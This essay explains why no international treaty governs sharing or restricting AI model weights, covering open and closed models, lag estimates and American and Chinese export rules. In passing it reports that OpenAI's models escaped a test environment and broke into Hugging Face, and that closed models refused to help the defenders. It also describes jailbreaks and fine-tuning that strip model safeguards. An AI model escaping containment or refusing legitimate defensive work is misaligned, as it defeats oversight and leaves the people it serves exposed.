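# Why there is no global treaty on sharing or controlling AI model weights

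## Model weights and the agreements proposed for them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Developers store them as ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the system and change how it behaves. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep theirs private and sell only access to the model over the internet. No binding international agreement governs who may publish model weights, pass them on, hold them or demand them from someone else, although states have long had treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

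### What weights are and where they come from

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the network repeatedly makes mistakes and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. For a language model, the task is typically to predict the next fragment of a text. If L is the size of the error and w is one weight, the usual rule replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w increases and η is a small step size. The algorithm updates all the weights together and repeats this across billions or trillions of examples.

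Pre-training, the longest phase, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then makes the resulting model useful, for instance by rewarding good answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The process produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the length of that list at hundreds of billions to trillions of entries and calls the machinery inside "effectively opaque to human observers". An arms inspector can weigh a drum of uranium or sample a chemical, but someone who opens a weight file learns almost nothing about what the model can do without running and testing it.

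The weights are only part of the product that most people use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers often add filters, separate from the weights, that block harmful requests or answers. A person who obtains only the weight files gets the model without those filters.

### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else has hosted access, which means they send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. Some companies let customers adapt a closed model through the programming interface but keep the weights themselves, and some developers publish training data and code along with the weights.

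"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines it to mean only that the trained parameters are available, which implies nothing about the training data, the code or the licence. For example, the licence for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, required any business with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

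For a treaty, the important difference between closed and open models is who controls them after release. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, cut off a customer, or repair a flaw for everyone at once, but loses these powers if it publishes the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, issued a statement urging the US government to support open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they conceded in it that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

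Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cited a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A treaty signed tomorrow would therefore come after developers had already released much of what it might cover.

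### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to radiology, and a criminal can use it to undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

Distillation is the training of one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it requires only those outputs, it can transfer capability from a closed model through hosted access, without transferring the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples, and that distillation speeds the spread of existing capabilities but cannot directly advance the frontier.

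Both techniques make it hard to draft a rule about "the weights of model X". Further training produces a different file with different abilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same number of parameters, and it scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams. With distillation, a treaty could secure every weight file and the capability could still spread through the model's outputs. Negotiators could not simply ban distillation either. The 32 signatories of the July statement defended training on another model's outputs as a widely used development technique, and asked policymakers to distinguish it from unlawful extraction.

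### Half an hour on a fast line

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second line carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so it would transfer the file in about 27 minutes. A 1-gigabit connection, which many homes have, would take about four and a half hours.

Real files can be smaller still, because developers can store each number at reduced precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison gives the model's download size as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. The 10-gigabit line would carry the download in about 21 minutes.

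Using a copy of the weights is harder than making one, because some open-weight models need specialised hardware, though others are small enough for a personal device. Even so, physical contraband is a poor comparison. A company that sends its weights abroad still has them, whereas a state that ships uranium abroad has less afterwards and its records show the loss. Theft would also leave the original weights in place. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

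### Three different treaties

People who call for a treaty on model weights, or explain why there is none, may have any of three agreements in mind.

A restriction treaty would limit the publication, transfer or possession of certain weights. The choice among these determines who is bound. A ban on publication binds the relatively few developers who can train such models. A ban on transfer also covers private sales and gifts between allied governments. A limit on possession applies to everyone who has downloaded the file, including people who did so when it was legal.

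A sharing treaty would oblige its parties to give others weights or guaranteed access to models. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* describes the broader idea behind it, in which the states that lead in AI would commit to sharing future benefits with allies, unaligned states and even rivals, in the hope of avoiding an arms race and spreading prosperity. They could share these benefits as hosted access or money instead of weights.

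The third kind is a wider treaty on AI development that covers weights in one clause or as a consequence of another rule. Scher and colleagues, for instance, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track the chips that such runs need. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a threshold of training compute above which developers would face audits of their models, governance and information security. The security audits would cover the protection of weights from theft. These plans aim mainly at computation because inspectors have some hope of finding and counting chips.

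A treaty restricting the transfer of model weights could forbid what a treaty on sharing them requires. If a government with a frontier model sent the weights to the science ministry of a country that has none, it would be keeping its promise under a sharing treaty but might be committing the breach that a restriction treaty exists to prevent. The two kinds of treaty also face different hurdles. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies intrusive monitoring, which can expose sensitive information, as a hurdle for security agreements, and the continued enforcement of early promises as a hurdle for benefit-sharing.

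The same split appeared in diplomacy in June 2026, when China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation while the G7 group of rich democracies discussed "trusted partner" access to American models (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Hosted access is a possible compromise, because a country can use a model whose weights never leave the supplier. But the country then depends on a supplier who can switch the service off, and a state that wants weights to escape that dependence will not regard hosted access as equivalent.

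### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to have put forward a negotiating text on restricting or sharing model weights. The United States and China have turned to national export controls. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, which its draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limits to non-military uses. The Council of Europe has a 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and researchers have published draft treaties of their own.

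The closest thing to a treaty on model weights that governments have signed is the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO leans towards sharing. Its objectives and functions, as listed by RCC, a regional body for communications authorities, include wider access to AI technologies and support for an "open-source ecosystem", but such support does not oblige anyone to share model weights.

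Governments have not agreed on whether there should be a treaty on model weights or what it would be for, so they have not reached the stage of negotiating its wording. Hedlin found that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the question of what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention, although AI safety was high on the agenda of many policymakers. There is also little shared practice to build on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

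The missing purpose affects the substance of a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties to a limit on AI development could safely relax it, and points out that they would have to agree on the reason for the limit as well as the limit itself. Possible reasons include human extinction, a breakdown of military deterrence, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. For weights, each would lead to a different treaty. A state worried about pandemics would want to control a small model with dangerous biological knowledge, whoever has it, while a state worried about deterrence would care mainly about whether its rival has the strongest model.

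Finke also recalls that states accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have thought too costly or an affront to their sovereignty, because they believed strongly enough that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. He assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would feel similarly strongly about the risks of AI. That assumption may be right for a treaty on AI as a whole, but it is much less safe for one on weights, because many of the companies and governments concerned regard open publication as good.

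An agreement of any of the three kinds would need the following, roughly in this order, since the later items are hard to settle while the earlier ones are open:

- a purpose that the parties share
- a scope, meaning a definition of the models and copies it covers
- verification that the others are complying
- protection for the commercial and military secrets that verification could expose
- an exchange of benefits between states that have frontier models and states that do not
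- reasons for rivals to comply when cheating would pay
- a forum in which to negotiate and run it

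## The dispute over whether weights should be restricted at all

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing the weights of capable models does more harm than good, so a treaty restricting weights would have no agreed purpose. Most of the dispute is about the strongest models, and hardly anyone objects to publishing a model that transcribes speech or sorts invoices.

### The case for restriction

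The case for restriction begins with the fact that nobody can take back published weights, so the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, cut off customers and repair flaws. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous abilities.

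Safeguards inside the weights are a poor substitute for restricting the weights, because fine-tuning can remove those safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimated the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison calls for some caution because the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells it as a closed product. But SaferAI, a nonprofit with no model to sell, found something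 similar in Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks.

A government that holds back a harmless model can release it later, and the world loses the benefits of a few months' use. If the government allows the release of a dangerous model, it has no comparable remedy, because published weights cannot be recalled. This is a good reason to examine a model carefully before publishing it, but it does not show that any particular model is dangerous.

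Restricting weights could also give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available on the open internet. The value of withholding weights therefore depends partly on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent.

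### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates from the second half of 2026 put the delay at between three and seven months, though they measure different things.

AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber capabilities and combines two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. The other was a set of simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of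 six to ten months in its internal tests.

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch combines many cyber benchmarks into one index. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

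*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag, which is for general ability. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index of mixed benchmarks. A closed Claude model had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag up to different dates. Raschka also gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 4 November, the day its weights came out, as 64 days. The figure grew to 93 only because 29 days had passed, since neither model had changed. Epoch's estimate also measures the lag up to the date of the analysis. If the lag is measured only up to late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Epoch's scores imply roughly four to six months, which is close to AISI's result.

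The measured lag also depends on the subject of the test and whether its questions are public. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, shorter than its cyber figure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at eight to ten months where the test data were private and four to six where they were public. This is probably because developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material resembling the public tests.

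Every comparison with released models also leaves out models that companies keep private. Raschka counts only closed models available to the public and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government worried about the strongest model in existence would have to account for that hidden lead, while one worried about what a criminal can obtain would care more about when a model was released.

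Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays constant, because closed models are improving too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had broadly held since July. But Kimi K3.1 Pro now matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. People could therefore download a model much better at attacking networks than any they could download in the summer.

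### The case for openness

Supporters' first argument for open weights is that they increase competition. A start-up can download a good model instead of training one or paying a frontier company for every request, and several firms can host the same model and compete on price. The savings can be large, for attackers as well as start-ups. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

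Local control is a second benefit. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot alter or retire the copy it depends on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. For some governments, local copies are also a route to national independence.

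Access to weights also lets outsiders study a model's internal workings and look for faults that its developer missed or did not disclose. AISI does some of its own safety research this way, even though it has given some of the clearest warnings that releasing weights is irreversible. However, finding and fixing a fault this way does not repair the copies that other people already hold.

The best example of defensive use of open weights comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data because they could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help contain the attack. The incident counts against the view that closed models are the safe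 ones, since they both carried out the break-in and refused to help the defenders. But it does not show that defenders need unrestricted public release, because a hosted service that gave verified defenders a less restricted model might have worked as well.

Supporters of open weights also argue that restricting publication in one country gives an advantage to developers elsewhere who still publish. American restrictions would not remove Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer, and businesses that wanted open weights would have more reason to choose Chinese ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones continued. The argument is a strong objection to a national ban on publication but a weaker one to a treaty. A treaty that bound all the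 leading publishers would remove the advantage of continuing to publish while others stop, though getting them all to join would be a separate problem.

### The letter of July 2026

Nearly 200 start-ups combined these arguments in an open letter to President Trump on 22 July, asking him not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July. On the day of the letter, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before.

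The larger companies followed two days later with their statement supporting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to fund computing and shared datasets for researchers and start-ups. They concede that releasing weights means losing control over them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

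The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral. ComplexDiscovery reported that OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, joined within a day, and that the list had reached 77 by 28 July, still without Amazon or Anthropic. The version on Microsoft's site has more than 250 signatories, now including Amazon but not Anthropic.

Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and venture capital firms fund companies that would struggle to pay for frontier models. Anthropic, the main absentee, has an opposing interest, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business.

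Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He objected to banning American businesses from using Chinese weights, arguing that the people likely to misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks are not legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

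Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world needs both open and closed frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic and Nvidia both reject a blanket ban, the point that drew the most attention, but they differ on whether openness makes the world safer. Huang says it strengthens safety and cybersecurity, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks broad access to capable models is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

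The letter's signatories and Amodei also differ over when to act. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Its signatories are close to Amodei's position if they count test results as a demonstration. But if they mean harm that has already happened, there will be no evidence until after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

### Banning, listing or labelling

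Since July the American government has stopped well short of a ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the distillation allegations had not led it to put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign companies. The effect of such a listing is doubtful anyway. ComplexDiscovery explains that it mainly limits what others may export to the company, and Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3.

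In November, the US Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make American companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer service. Officials wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger Beijing or American industry.

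Labelling would be difficult. Two days after that story appeared, the House Homeland Security Committee published its findings on how Chinese weights spread through American business. A firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from. The committee compared the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid carriers $5 billion to replace, and judged AI models harder to trace than hardware.

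A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, arguing that they lower costs across industries, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

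These proposals are about whose models American companies should use. A restriction treaty would have to settle whether anyone, including an American company, may publish a model with certain abilities. The US government could ban every Chinese model from American offices without taking a position on that question.

### What a published model adds

Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, which is the expected harm over some period if a model's weights are released, minus the expected harm if they are not. The expected harm without the release includes what people could do with search engines, closed models and weights already in circulation. A model that gives correct instructions for something dangerous may therefore add little risk if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

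Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford made this idea central to the policy debate in 2023. They argued that evidence of added danger was thin compared with the alarm, and cautioned against blanket restrictions. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached a compatible conclusion in its report on models with widely available weights. ComplexDiscovery summarises the report's advice as monitoring the evidence instead of restricting weights immediately. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it was bound to need revising as models improved.

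The evidence changed quickly in the summer of 2026. In July the American and British testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models with their safeguards off did so on an average of 20 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. It also reports that GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 54.4% on that benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai achieved this through fine-tuning alone and had not set out to improve the model's attacking skills that much.

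Z.ai itself thought the result serious enough to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. That was shorter than the months Anthropic's defenders had with Mythos Preview, but it shows that a committed publisher of open weights accepted the principle of testing before release.

Software makers often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing. Skilled people could already do this, but the model makes it cheaper and faster, and so available to people who lack the skill or cannot hire it.

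Evidence from actual crimes is harder to interpret. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But the reports do not establish whether the attacker would have succeeded with another tool, which one would need to know to measure marginal risk.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and whose publication signed the July letter, made the boldest case that the added risk is tolerable. Lambert had argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more cyber incidents but no sudden change in kind. When Lambert made that argument, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have happened. A run of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people in the industry called "Black October".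 In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal must still get people to visit a malicious website.

The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence than it looks that releasing weights is safe. Defenders had spent the previous five months repairing software with the help of Mythos Preview, so attackers with GLM-5.3 faced better-protected targets than they would have faced in April. If this head start worked, one would expect few attacks in September, and their rarity reveals little about what would happen after a release without one. But if those who predicted disaster credit the head start every time disaster fails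 to happen, no evidence could ever count against their view.

Cyberattacks may also be easier to defend against, because a software company can sometimes send a fix to millions of machines within days. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. An open model could help both sides equally and still leave the attacker far ahead. Amodei presents this as a possibility to be tested, and supporters of openness can fairly ask for the results before accepting restrictions.

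Regulators who apply the marginal-risk test to one release at a time can miss risk that builds up across releases. Suppose each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the last. No single release looks alarming, but together they add 20 points, and nobody can withdraw any of them. The first model to cross a dangerous threshold adds most of the risk, since later models of equal ability add almost none. A treaty would therefore do most of its good before such a model is first published. Once a developer outside the treaty had published one, members would be giving up the benefits of openness for very little extra safety.

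### Diplomacy without a shared premise

Nuclear diplomacy had a better starting point because most states accepted that more nuclear-armed countries would make the world more dangerous, even though they argued for years about inspections and what the nuclear powers owed everyone else. In 1961, seven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

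There is no agreement that model weights should be restricted. The Chinese government supports publishing them as state policy, members of the US Congress want more American open models, and even Anthropic regards harmless open models as a public good. A diplomat who proposed a general limit on publication would be asking other governments to give up something they value, and many would suspect the aim was to protect companies that sell closed models.

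The most promising common ground is on narrower issues, such as safety testing and biological weapons. Amodei argues that safety testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a reason to test before publishing. But a company that delays its own release still decides when to publish, while a treaty would require the company and its government to accept that it might never be allowed to.

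## Deciding which models a treaty would cover

Even if governments agreed on a treaty's purpose, they would still have to define which models it covers. The definition would have to separate dangerous models from harmless ones in a way that an official could apply to a particular file. Lawmakers and researchers have mostly relied on four measures: training computation, the number of parameters, the model's rank among other models, and its dangerous abilities.

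### What each test measures and misses

Training compute is the most popular test, partly because developers can calculate it before the model exists. For a standard language model it is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter needs about two operations per fragment to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model that uses 400 billion parameters and trains on 50 trillion fragments therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Few organisations can afford that much computing, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without anyone having to examine their models.

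But the compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. It doesn't reflect gains from better methods, cleaner data, or letting a finished model work longer on each answer. Developers can also disagree about what to count, such as failed runs or the compute used to produce artificial training data. A weight file contains no record of any of this, so an inspector who found one would depend on the developer's accounts.

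Parameters are much easier to count, since anyone with the file can do it exactly, but they are a poor guide to ability. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters for each fragment. Suppose one has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments. Training it takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many as the 400-billion-parameter model above, even though it is five times the size. A developer could also avoid a 2-trillion limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion, with very little loss of ability.

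A rule based on rank, such as "the ten best models in the world", would not need amending as models improved. But it could cover harmless models while leaving out the eleventh-best, even if that model could help design a virus. A model would also drop off the list once enough better ones appeared, even though it was no less dangerous. Someone would have to choose the benchmark used to rank models, and developers could escape the rule by deliberately scoring lower on it.

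Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to the purpose of a restriction treaty. A treaty based on such tests could cover a small model with expert knowledge of viruses and exclude a huge one with none. But while a test can show that a model has an ability, it can hardly prove that the model lacks one. Better prompts, more computing time or some fine-tuning may bring out abilities the testers missed. Testing also can't begin until the model exists, and by then a thief may be able to take it.

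Nuclear inspectors have a steadier measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, each roughly enough to make a bomb. Critics have long called these figures too high, but the physics behind them does not change.

### The American rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration added model weights to American export controls through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. CCID's Chinese translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (赛迪智库, 2025), describes the framework as an interim final rule that tightened the controls on advanced chips and created a new entry for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is 4E091, in which 4 is the category for computers and E means technology, as distinct from equipment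 or software.

The entry applied to closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted all published weights. It also left out closed weights less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its coverage would have shrunk as published models improved. A company would have needed a licence to send covered weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and some close allies.

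Under this exemption, a developer might have needed a licence to put its weights in one foreign data centre but not to publish them on the internet, which is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to keep commercial and military advantages from rivals, because weights that everyone already has give nobody an advantage, but it is harder to justify for a model that has not yet been published.

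The rule was never tested in practice. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Removing the rule from the regulations requires a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The department promised to publish one later but does not appear to have done so by the end of 2025. ECCN 4E091 therefore seems to have remained in the regulations, unenforced, for at least the rest of that year.

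### China's Announcement No. 48

China's attempt is more recent and uses more tests. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue has two parts, one for technologies that may not be exported and a much longer one for technologies whose export is restricted.

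The draft would restrict a large model that met any one of three conditions, according to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

Rules based on sensitive training data can cover models of any size. The draft would restrict exports of models trained on China's "important data" and prohibit exports of those trained on its "core data", two categories from Chinese data-security law. A treaty could apply the same idea to biology, where a fairly small model might become dangerous if trained on detailed data about viruses. But a model's weights contain no readable record of the data or compute used to train it.

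The draft also has performance tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Rong reports that it would restrict, for example, planning technology that can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them, or technology that lets an agent choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. These figures are specific enough to test, but they measure general competence, so the draft could restrict an agent that books business trips and miss a simpler one built to attack water systems. The draft partly deals with this by also considering use, moving high-performing agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

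AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China's draft export rules cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through programming interfaces. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the distinction depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The technology moves if a Chinese company installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but not if the customer sends requests to a model in China.

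### A first open release under the Chinese draft

China exempts open weights only if they are already public, though many reports of the announcement left the impression that it exempts all open weights, as the American rule did. The ministry's text excludes technology that "has already" entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. For new open-source releases of AI technology, the spokesperson promised automatic licences, so that a company could export almost as soon as it had filed the paperwork. The first open release of a restricted model would therefore still count as an export that needs a licence. Automatic licensing would not help with a model on the prohibited list, because companies cannot apply for a licence to export one.

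Rong's examples include Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which all have more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 would face a real restriction, because the other three have published weights. The draft would therefore restrict Baidu, which kept its weights private, more than the companies that published theirs, whereas a treaty against publication would do the opposite.

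The catalogue is still a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. This requirement applies until the final version comes into force, and the ministry can extend it to other cases by notice. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and those that register must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

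The clause about foreign owners covers a case that a treaty on "transfers" could easily miss, in which someone acquires a model by buying the company that made it. Rong traces China's concern to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale.

Registration has not stopped open releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, said on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. State media have an interest in making the process look painless, but a later release is consistent with this account. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion line, on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement.

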